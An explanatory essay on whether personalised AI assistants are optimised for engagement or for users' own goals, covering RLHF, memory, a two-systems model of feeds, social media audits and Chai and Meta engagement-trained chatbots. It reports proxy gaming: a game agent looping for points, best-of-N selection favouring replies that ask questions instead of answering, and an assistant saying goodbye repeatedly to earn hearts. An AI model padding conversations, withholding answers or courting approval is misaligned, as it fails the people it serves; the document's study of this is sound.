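# Engagement or the user's own goals: what a personalised AI assistant is optimised for

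## What a personalised assistant can be optimised for

A conversational assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text with billions of numbers that developers set by training. Personalisation means changing an assistant's behaviour for one user based on information the system has or infers about them. A personalised assistant may keep its answers short for someone who dislikes long ones, or leave meat out of a meal plan because the user mentioned a month ago that they were vegetarian.

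Developers need a target they can measure to train an assistant. One candidate is engagement, which is how much people use the product, measured by messages per session, time spent, or the share of users who return. Another is whether users got what they came for. The two targets often agree, since people stop using an assistant that doesn't help them, but they can also conflict.

Ana, an invented user, tells her assistant on Monday that she has a job offer in another city and wants to decide by Friday whether to accept it. She is asking for guidance, which *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a usage study that OpenAI ran with a Harvard economist, puts at 28.3% of ChatGPT conversations, about level with writing at 28.1%. The guidance category is much wider than life decisions like hers.

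### How developers make an assistant

Developers start with pre-training, in which they run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its numbers until it predicts each next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) well from the words before it. The model then gives each possible next word a probability, p(next word | words so far), and can continue any text by drawing one word after another from these probabilities. But the likeliest text after a question may be another question rather than an answer, so developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples in which an assistant replies the way they want.

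Reinforcement learning usually follows. In this method, as Gabriel explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. For an assistant, the action is a reply and the reward is a score for that reply. Nobody can score millions of replies by hand, so developers often train a reward model, a separate model that does the scoring. They show people two replies to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and fit the scores r to those judgements. A common formula is

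P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%; if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The formula works equally well whatever question the judges answered. Asking them which reply is more accurate can produce a different reward model than asking which they like better, even with the same pairs of replies. A developer can also do without judges and reward a reply whenever the user writes back. These choices may change the resulting assistant a great deal, even though the training process stays nearly the same.

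Any such score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the developer optimises in place of what matters. Gabriel recalls an agent trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He adds that even when a proxy is almost right, maximising it can lead to a result that is disastrous by the standard of the true objective.

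When an assistant is optimised for human judgements, it also matters who the judges are. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) collected figures from published work. In one project the five busiest contractors supplied half of the data, and in another roughly 20 workers supplied 80%. They called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and argued that an assistant trained on such data was already implicitly personalised to the contractors.

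### Where personalisation enters

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) represents explicit personalisation by adding one term, the user, to the model's next-word probability: p(next word | words so far, user). Developers can supply this term in several ways.

Users can tell an assistant what they want from it by writing standing instructions in their settings. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) found this feature in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. For example, a user might ask for short answers and no flattery.

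Memory is information from earlier conversations that the assistant stores and uses in later ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024, the system saved facts mainly when it had a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that picks out context from past chats without a request. By the 2026 version, memory had become an inferred profile of the user. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes this profile as prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, which the user can read and correct.

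The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's own tests of successive versions, success at recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% in 2026, and the score for taking personal preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. The tests measure whether a reply uses what the system has stored, for example by suggesting vegetarian dishes to a vegetarian, so an assistant could score perfectly whether it was optimised for engagement or for the user's own goals.

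Stored information commonly reaches the model as text in the prompt, next to the user's question. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two limits on selecting this text, the quality of the retrieval system and the shortage of material about new users. The prompt can also set how readily the model uses the memories it receives. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains two instructions that differ only in this respect. Under the ordinary one, the model should use a memory where it is clearly relevant and not force in unrelated ones. Under the aggressive one, it should always look for a connection and omit a memory only when it is completely unrelated and would actively mislead. Suppose Ana asks for the average rent in the new city. With the same model and stored facts, she gets a figure under the ordinary instruction, perhaps beside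 her present rent, while under the aggressive one the figure may come with remarks on her running club and her sister's wedding.

Developers can also personalise an assistant through training. They can collect preference judgements from one user, or from a group of similar users, and fit a reward model to those alone. They can also train the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, a method called direct preference optimisation. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) lists work of both kinds. Training separately for each user or group takes more effort, but a single reward model has to average everyone's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that if one user likes a formal style, another a casual one and another a technical one, a shared score loses what each of them wanted. The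 same paper argues that prompts can steer surface behaviour but struggle to change how a model reasons. It expects a combination of prompts for the immediate context and training for stable preferences.

None of these routes determines what the assistant is optimised for. If the assistant has stored that Ana's sister lives in the new city, it can use that fact to help her weigh the offer or to keep her talking. Providers have reasons of both kinds for building such features. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, judges that they are responding primarily to user demand, because an assistant is more useful when people can build on earlier conversations. It adds that providers also see the potential for greater engagement, longer sessions and higher conversion rates. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026)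 likewise describes the traditional role of personalisation as improving both usability and engagement.

### An early attempt to set bounds

Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2023, before ChatGPT had memory, to prepare for a product they expected soon. They pictured many branches of one model, each adapted to a user's feedback, much as a recommender system (the software that picks the next video or product) adapts to a viewer. In the products that followed, much of the adapting happens in the prompt instead. By the time of their 2024 article, models could accept far longer prompts, enough to hold an entire user profile.

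Their list of benefits and risks still holds up. They paired many of the benefits with risks, arguing that the same mechanism produces both. For example, an assistant that better predicts its user's intentions is more useful, so the user may come to depend on it too much. They also feared that companies would use personalised models to compete for attention, as they do with social media feeds.

They proposed three tiers of rules to limit personalisation. In Tier One, the company that provides the model must block output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content. In Tier Two, the provider or a company that builds an application on the model may add its own restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints on contentious topics. In Tier Three, users set their own preferences, such as a sarcastic tone. No lower tier can override a higher one, so a user could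 not set the assistant to explain bomb-making.

The scheme sorts types of reply. It lets Ana influence tone and content, but not what the provider trains the assistant to maximise. In the 2024 article, Kirk and colleagues were careful not to claim that a personalised model produces outcomes its user would endorse on reflection, least of all when it learns from implicit signals such as conversational cues.

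### What Ana asks for, what she says she wants, and what is good for her

On Wednesday Ana asks the assistant to compare rents in the two cities, which is her immediate request. Her stated goal, what she says she wants from the assistant overall, is to decide by Friday. What is good for her is separate from both and depends on how each choice would suit her life.

What Ana asks for can easily conflict with her stated goal of deciding by Friday. If on Thursday night she asks for ten more neighbourhoods to look at, the assistant can do exactly as she asks and help her miss her deadline. The stated goal can itself be a poor guide. If her employer would happily wait another week, and she has not yet found out whether her partner could find work there, a decision by Friday would be worse than a later one. She may also have an unstated goal that the system must infer. For example, her father may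 be ill and she may want to stay within two hours of him. That goal is hers whether or not she mentions it, but the assistant has only hints to go on and may infer wrongly.

Gabriel distinguishes six things to which a developer might align an AI system: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Following instructions literally can produce results the person did not want, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. In *Position* (2024), a revealed preference is what a person's behaviour shows they prefer, while an informed preference is what they would want if they were rational and informed.

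Engagement is a measure of revealed preferences, because it counts behaviour. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that clicks and choices are a weak foundation because the preferences behind them may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that people have limited them to what they think they can get. If Ana sends forty messages in an evening, she may be finding the assistant valuable or she may be anxious and unable to stop, and the message count is the same in both cases.

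Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the company's intentions for its model, Claude should consider a user's wellbeing alongside her immediate desires, her final goals and her autonomy, which is her right to decide matters within her own life. Concern for Ana's wellbeing therefore does not require the assistant to decide what is good for her and steer her towards it. Reliance on the assistant is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it, relying on the assistant does her no harm, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document.

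Existing products already rank some of a user's wants above others. Clark and colleagues took 65 standing instructions that people had shared on Reddit and had a second model test whether GPT-5 Chat, an OpenAI model, followed them. When a new message conflicted with the standing instruction, GPT-5 Chat consistently followed the new message. For example, when a user had asked for concise answers and the tester then asked for three paragraphs, it wrote three paragraphs. For length that seems right, since the latest request is probably the best evidence of what the person wants. It would be wrong for an instruction such as "don't let me put this decision off", which is meant to override the user's later requests.

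### Two assistants for Ana

Suppose two companies each offer Ana an assistant. One judges its assistant by how many messages she sends this week and whether she comes back next week. The other judges its assistant by whether she reaches a decision by Friday and still stands by it three months later.

Suppose Ana is deciding whether to accept a job offer and consults two assistants, one optimised to help her decide and the other to keep her using it. On Monday she can hardly tell them apart. Both ask about the salary and the rent, and both give sound answers, because bad ones would drive her away. On Thursday she writes that she is nearly sure she will accept. The first assistant asks about the one thing still open, her partner's work, suggests that she discuss it with her partner that evening, and stops there. The second offers to compare neighbourhoods, asks how she feels about leaving her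 colleagues, and proposes a fresh list of pros and cons for the morning. Training can produce this behaviour without any engineer intending it, because it makes the assistant more likely to give replies that tended to precede further messages.

In a hypothetical example, Ana might send 60 messages to an assistant optimised for engagement and still be undecided on Friday, or send 15 to one optimised for her own goals and have made up her mind by then. The first assistant would get four times as many messages even though it failed to help her decide, which was her stated goal.

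Companies reply that the conflict shrinks over a longer period. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats a return as evidence of usefulness. It argues that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want more from it and keep subscribing. This is plausible for Ana, who may come back to plan the move after settling the job question. Returning is weaker evidence of usefulness when people come back out of habit or distress, and a return visit looks the same in the data whatever its cause.

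Revenue can add another target. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users, and also argues for clearly labelled advertising when people are "close to a decision", as Ana is on Thursday. A provider that sold advertising to removal firms would gain if she moved, however few messages she sent. Neither of the two assistants is optimised for that.

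Whether Ana stands by her decision after three months is also a proxy. People come to accept what they have chosen, so she might endorse either answer. The company also has to wait three months for her verdict, and gets it only if she answers the survey, whereas it gets message counts for every user the same day at almost no cost.

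## When engagement tracks what users want and when it does not

A company that judges its assistant by how much people use it assumes that people use what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of when that assumption holds. The company in their model wants its users to be as well off as possible, and it goes wrong only because it can see what they do but not how much they benefit. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

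Removing the profit motive does not solve this problem, though a profit motive would add others. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that someone who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank a feed purely for the user's benefit would have only the same behaviour to go on and would make the same mistake.

### The two-systems model

The model concerns a feed, such as a stream of short videos, that a user watches one item at a time. It divides the user into two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 that reacts only to the item on the screen and a reflective system 2 that looks ahead and decides whether to open the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a judgement about which system should prevail and cannot be established mathematically.

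Four quantities describe the content and the user's alternatives:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The authors call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still has something to gain from the next one. They call this the content's span.
- v is the average value to system 2 of an item while it is still gaining.
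- W is what the user could have got by spending the time of one item on something else.

A session has two parts. In the first, the user is still gaining. There is always a first item, a second useful one follows with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of useful items is

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

System 1 makes no difference here, because system 2 would have carried on anyway. The second part begins when system 2 has had enough. If the last item appealed to system 1, the user watches another regardless, and then perhaps another, which adds on average

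p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

items of no use to her. The expected length of a session is the sum of the two:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

She gains v from each useful item and gives up W for every item, useful or not. Her expected net utility is therefore

utility = v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]

System 2 knows roughly what a visit is worth. If the answer is negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

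### A worked case

The numbers in this table are illustrative, with W = 1 throughout.

| Content | p | q | v | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 14, if she came | −4, so she does not come |
| Useful for longer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Slower to be useful | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 11 | 1 |

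At first, the user gets five useful items on average and one more that she would have done better to skip. She gains 10 and gives up 6, for a net gain of 4. Suppose the company changes what it shows and sessions get longer. If they grow to nine items because the content is harder to stop watching, her net gain falls to 1. It rises to 9 if sessions grow to eleven items because the content stays useful for longer. A company that sees only session lengths would count both changes as improvements.

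At p = 0.9 a session would leave her worse off, so with foresight she does not open the feed. The turning point is p = 5/6, where a session lasts ten items and her net utility is zero. A company that raises p in small steps while watching session length will see sessions lengthen steadily until the user gets no net benefit from the product, and any further increase will make her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with heavy social media users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

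Sessions can also lengthen because people take longer to get what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. In the last row of the table, the span is 0.9, but each useful item is worth only 1.2. The session lasts eleven items, the same as in the row above, but the user comes out 1 ahead instead of 9. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content leaves users worse off than the best content would, it is either more moreish, or longer in span and lower in value.

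Up to a point, moreish content can be good for users, and engagement is then a good guide to its value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that v is 2 when p is zero and rises by the same amount as p, as it might if an assistant's lively manner made its explanations both more enjoyable and harder to leave. With q at 0.8, net utility rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from zero to 0.55, then falls, reaching zero near p = 0.9.

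It is a good guide in general if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Let α be the highest p of any available content, and let every v lie within β of some typical value v₀. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a company maximising session length then costs its users at most

2β × (length of the best session) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If α and β are both 0.1, v₀ is 2 and the best session has five items, the loss is at most about 1.2. A reference tool that people consult and then close might meet both conditions.

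The company cannot observe p and q directly, but it can look for signs of them by asking people how long they meant to stay. In the second row of the table, the user wants five items but watches nine. The excess of four equals p/(1 − p), so p = 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against turning this measure into a target, since people who never use a product regret no time on it. The company can also track the number of users. System 2 decides whether to open the feed, so if sessions grow longer while fewer people come, the content is probably moreish.

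For the same reason, a return visit is better evidence than a long session, which gives some support to OpenAI's practice of tracking returns. But in the model, people return whenever they gain anything from a visit, so a user who comes out 1 ahead returns just as one who comes out 9 ahead does. The model also doesn't account for people returning out of habit.

### From feeds to conversation

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about posts and videos, and they did not estimate p or q for any real product. How far their model applies to assistants depends on how closely using an assistant resembles browsing posts and videos.

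A video feed can start the next item by itself, while a conversation continues only if the user writes something. In the model, anything that makes the user stop and choose gives system 2 a chance to leave. This should make conversation less moreish than a feed with autoplay. A reply that ends with an offer weakens the effect, because the user can say "yes" with almost no thought.

Suggested follow-up questions may further weaken the link between engagement and what users want. In an extension of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user picks the next item from several, and system 1 takes over if any of them appeals to it. If an assistant showed three suggestions, each with an independent 30% chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But more options also give system 2 more to choose from, and Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case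 in which they leave the user better off after a shorter session.

Of the ways engagement can diverge from what users want, slowness probably carries over best to AI assistants. An assistant that spreads a comparison of two cities' rents over five replies instead of one generates more messages without appealing to the user's impulses.

The model's arithmetic does not apply directly to an assistant. In the model, each item's value is independent of the others, but the tenth reply in a conversation depends on the nine before it. Much of the value may also arrive at once. If Ana, the invented user with a job offer to answer by Friday, reaches a decision after the twelfth message, it makes little sense to assign the same v to all twelve. The model's content also stays the same from visit to visit, while an assistant with memory adapts.

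Users of an assistant can also say what they want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), which also divides the user in two, the algorithm responds to the user's behaviour, so someone whose impulses keep her on the wrong content can steer it only by engaging less. For example, if a person wants calm music while she works but lets other music play for longer, a service that earns more from longer listening has no incentive to play calm music until she cuts back. With an assistant, Ana can type that she wants to settle the matter tonight. But people are not always good at saying what they want, so a developer should not go by their words alone and ignore what they do.

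### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with lotteries. Their 267 American subjects first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries with money prizes. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with real payments at stake. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, either a subject's earlier choices or that subject's instructions, and had it predict the new choices.

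The model predicted 74% of them correctly from the choices and 71% from the instructions. It got 65% with no information about the subject, so neither source adds much. The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically reliable but small. Collecting choices takes little effort, though, and two of them did as well as the written instructions when the problems were not easy.

The problem seems to be how subjects described their preferences. When Ellis and Huang had Claude describe a subject's preferences from the 13 choices, predictions from that description reached 73%, about as good as from the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. A written description could therefore convey the information, but most subjects did not write one that did. Subjects whose choices departed most often from expected utility theory,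 the standard economic account of consistent choice under risk, had the most difficulty, perhaps because their preferences take more explaining.

Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Subjects could not reliably tell which worked better for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the better source when they had to hand their decisions to one or the other, no reliable improvement on chance. Letting users choose in a settings page whether the assistant follows their behaviour or their instructions would therefore not solve the problem.

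Models also differ in which source they follow. When they had both the choices and the instructions, and the two pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A developer who supplies both kinds of evidence therefore hasn't yet determined which one the model will follow.

The experiment has a serious limit as evidence about engagement. Ellis and Huang scored each source by how well it predicted further choices, which favoured choices from the start. This is reasonable for lotteries, where a considered choice is about as good a standard as anyone has. But choosing one gamble does not pull a person into choosing ten more, so lotteries lack the conflict between impulse and reflection that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. If someone keeps scrolling at midnight against her own intentions, her past behaviour may predict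 tomorrow's scrolling very well but be a poor guide to what she wants. Ellis and Huang leave such cases to future research.

### What people say they value in a reply

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied assistants' replies using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how much qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity mattered to them. They then held several conversations, each of which began with up to four models answering the same message, and scored each of these answers out of 100.

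Length had the strongest association with the scores, although it did not appear in the survey. Among replies to the same message, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average, after controlling for the other features the researchers measured. This may be partly because participants also judged longer replies more factual and informative.

Whether people's stated priorities matched their scores depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. They first used rough measures computed from the text, such as counts of numbers and capitalised words for informativeness. People who said a quality mattered more to them gave its measure no detectable extra weight in their scores. The researchers then replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of the model that had written the reply. This time, people who ranked factuality highly did give relatively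 higher scores to models that others found factual. So a user who says she wants accuracy is giving the developer real information about her preferences, but a developer who reduces accuracy to a countable feature of the text may well lose that information.

Specific requests were easier to use. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight in their scores, even when the comments came from earlier conversations. The rules Chen and colleagues used to find these comments missed roughly four in five of them, so the strength of the link is uncertain.

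None of this helped much in predicting which reply a particular person would prefer. A model fitted to everyone's scores together put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding personal information raised that by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11. People did differ in stable ways, but a median of six conversations each was too little data to learn any one person's tastes. Longer histories or models newer than those of 2023 might change this result.

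The participants also scored answers fairly deliberately, reading several side by side and rating them out of 100. That is closer to filling in a survey than to continuing a conversation because the last reply ended with an interesting question. Seeing where people's impulses differ from their considered preferences requires studying products they use in their own time, and the best evidence comes from social media.

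### Feeds and stated preferences

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of the ranking algorithm on Twitter (now X). The algorithm ordered tweets by predicting whether a user would like them, reply, linger on them and so on. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

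Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political content, at least, the company was increasing use of the site by showing people tweets they said they wanted less. The two-systems model predicts this pattern when engagement is a fair guide to what users want for some content and a bad guide for the rest, although the audit did not measure impulse directly.

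Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the algorithm's ranking. But nearly all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Even on reflection, people may want to hear mostly from those who agree with them, so a sincere stated preference may still not serve them, or anyone else, well.

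The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to draw on, and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of those. It also doesn't show what people would do with such a feed over months. But the researchers cite some companies' experience that adding survey answers to the ranking improved retention. If that is true in general, what users say they want conflicts less with what keeps them coming back than with what keeps them scrolling in a single session.

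Some kinds of behaviour match people's stated values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, compared the stated values of 715 American X users with the values that a language model found in their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts people chose to follow matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match). The posts that the algorithm promoted from among these ran slightly against their values, with a correlation of −0.15.

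The users' likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies barely did, with a correlation of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people reply to things that annoy them. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much in the ranking as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which people reply to posts they object to and are then shown more of them. They had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they have not tested the loop experimentally.

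The finding about replies matters for anyone who measures an assistant by messages, because nearly everything a user does in a conversation is a reply. Users write back when an answer is useful and they want to build on it, but also when it is wrong or leaves out what they asked for. A reward based on conversation length would count all of these as success. Arguing with a stranger on X differs from correcting an assistant, so the correlations do not transfer, but replies to an assistant are at least as ambiguous.

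Surveys can mislead too, because people may describe the person they would like to be. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem by having 20 young adults arrange a news feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. The participants favoured accuracy and diversity, but balanced these against what that person would find relevant and entertaining. The study included only people who said they wanted good news sources but had engaged with poor ones, so it cannot show how common that gap is.

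### Which evidence suits which goal

Choices seem to be better evidence than descriptions for trade-offs that people make easily but describe badly. Ana may not be able to say how much salary she would give up for a shorter commute or a safer contract. An assistant could probably estimate this better from her choices between a few pairs of imaginary offers than from a paragraph she wrote about her attitude to risk. She would have to consider those choices carefully, with the alternatives in front of her. The time she spends reading about each neighbourhood is much weaker evidence.

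Direct requests are the best evidence of what a user wants from concrete features of a reply, such as its length. When she asks for a broad quality like accuracy, the developer knows what to aim for but needs other people's judgements of actual replies to find out which ones have that quality.

When impulse and reflection conflict, what the user says in advance matters most. If Ana writes on Monday that she must decide by Friday and tends to put things off, no record of her behaviour could replace that statement. An assistant that learned only from her requests on Thursday night for lists of neighbourhoods would conclude that she likes reading about them. Her statement could still be mistaken, so the assistant has reason to ask her about Friday before it gives her another list.

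Engagement is most informative about what users want when they have little to be impulsive about and one session is worth about as much to them as another, as when they look up a conversion rate or the spelling of a word. Decisions like Ana's meet neither condition. An assistant would also have to infer a goal such as staying near her father, which she has not yet stated or shown through her choices.

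## What happens when user behaviour becomes the reward

When a developer trains an assistant on what users do, any ambiguity in that behaviour affects what the assistant does as well as how a company reads its statistics. People also write back when an answer is incomplete, so an assistant trained to get replies can improve its score by leaving things out.

### The signals a developer can collect

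Two companies, Chai Research and Meta, have described such training in enough detail to compare the signals. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method behind Chai's app, which lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

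| Signal | Cost and supply | When it arrives | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | Free, and every reply yields a label | Within minutes | Replies that invite or require another message |
| The user asks for a new reply | Free, if the product has a button for it | Within seconds | Replies that seem acceptable at first reading |
| Star rating | Interrupts the user; Chai asks after 5% of replies | Within seconds | Avoiding bad replies |
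| Thumbs up, thumbs down or a heart | Free but rare; about 0.1% of Meta AI's replies get a heart | Usually within minutes | A warm tone and agreement |
| Return visit | Weeks of tracking users who stay on one version | Up to 30 days | Whatever brings people back, including habit |

Chai's users gave the full four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings separate bad replies from the rest but hardly distinguish a good reply from a better one. Irvine and colleagues found that conversations grew by 9% when they trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get at least two stars, and by 10% when they trained it to predict at least three. Training it to predict four stars had no clear effect.

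Commercial providers often want retention most, according to Irvine and colleagues, but it is slow and expensive to measure. The same users must keep the same chatbot for the whole period, and the result doesn't show which of several hundred replies brought someone back. Companies therefore train on a faster signal and check that it correlates with retention. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that when new users gave a heart to a 10 percentage point higher share of first-day replies, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and someone who likes the product on the first day may both give hearts and come back.

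### Chai's system

Chai built its chatbots for entertainment. Irvine and colleagues distinguished them from assistants that carry out tasks, and argued that chatbots for casual conversation should be optimised for engagement. Users of such an app often want only an enjoyable conversation, so their wish to continue is fairly good evidence that it is going well.

They started with GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then labelled each past reply i by what the user did next:

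yᵢ = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after reply i, and 0 otherwise

With K = 1, a reply counts as engaging if the user answers at all. K = 2 worked better, and larger values brought no further gain. A reward model, built on the small language model GPT-2, learned to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it:

R(reply) = P(y = 1 | reply, conversation so far)

The chatbot itself received no further training. Whenever a user wrote, it drafted N different replies at random, usually four, and the system sent the one with the highest R. This method is called best-of-N sampling.

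The training data came from 50 million partial conversations, which Chai also released to the public. Each full conversation provided one partial conversation for every chatbot reply in it. Each partial conversation ends with that reply and is labelled with how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for a new reply, and any star rating. The labels cost almost nothing because no annotator had to read the conversations.

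Irvine and colleagues tested each reward model by assigning users at random to the chatbot with or without it and comparing conversation lengths over twelve hours or more. A reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether the user kept writing lengthened conversations by 51%, while one trained on requests for a new reply lengthened them by 21%. The most promising versions went into thirty-day tests with at least 10,000 new users in each group. One such test compared three labels, with these changes relative to having no reward model:

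| The reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| keeps writing and does not ask for a new reply | +16.8% | +30.3% |

According to the paper's summary, the method makes conversations up to 70% longer, "which translates to a more than 30% increase in user retention". The thirty-day test gives little support for that link. The version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%, and the version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest gain in retention. The 70% figure is also hard to trace, since the largest gain reported in the results is 54%, part of which came from switching to a better chatbot. If avoiding disappointing replies brings more people back than prolonging conversations does, even a company that cares only about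 retention has a reason not to train on conversation length alone.

Much of the improvement may have come from removing poor replies. GPT-J was weak by present standards, and with four drafts to choose from, the reward model could discard the incoherent ones. An assistant that rarely writes incoherent replies has less to gain from this, so the same label would probably select more for whatever else keeps people writing.

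### A good answer with a bad label

Chai's label can be badly wrong when the user wants something done. Suppose Ana, still weighing her job offer, pastes a clause from her current contract and asks how much notice she must give. The assistant replies that she must give one month, counted from the day she hands in her resignation letter. She has what she needs and closes the app without sending another message, so the reply gets a 0.

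In another version of the conversation, the assistant first asks what kind of contract she has. She tells it, and it explains how notice periods work in general. She asks again, it tells her the answer is one month, and she leaves. With K = 2, the first reply gets a 1 because she sends two more messages after it, even though it gave her no information. The other two replies get a 0.

Suppose 20% of users who get the full answer at once send at least two more messages, compared with 70% of those who get a question back. A perfectly accurate reward model scores the answer 0.2 and the question 0.7. If the assistant asks a question back in 30% of its drafts, the chance that at least one of four drafts does so is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and the system sends that draft because it scores higher. The share of users who get a question instead of an answer rises from 30% to 76% without any change to the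 assistant's parameters or any error in the reward model. With sixteen drafts, the share would be over 99%.

A label based on requests for a new reply would have counted Ana's one-message conversation as a success, since she had no reason to ask for another answer. But it would miss faults that users don't notice right away. If the assistant had misread the clause and told her two weeks, she would have been just as satisfied until she handed in her letter.

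### Tests on Meta's users

Training on hearts had almost the opposite effect to training on continued conversation. Meta AI users often put a heart on the last reply of a pleasant chat, so replies containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (weighted 0.3). They compared three assistants that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was zero, 0.1 or 0.3.

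In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher weight by 28%. The tone became more cheerful, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher. With the higher weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not asked to leave.

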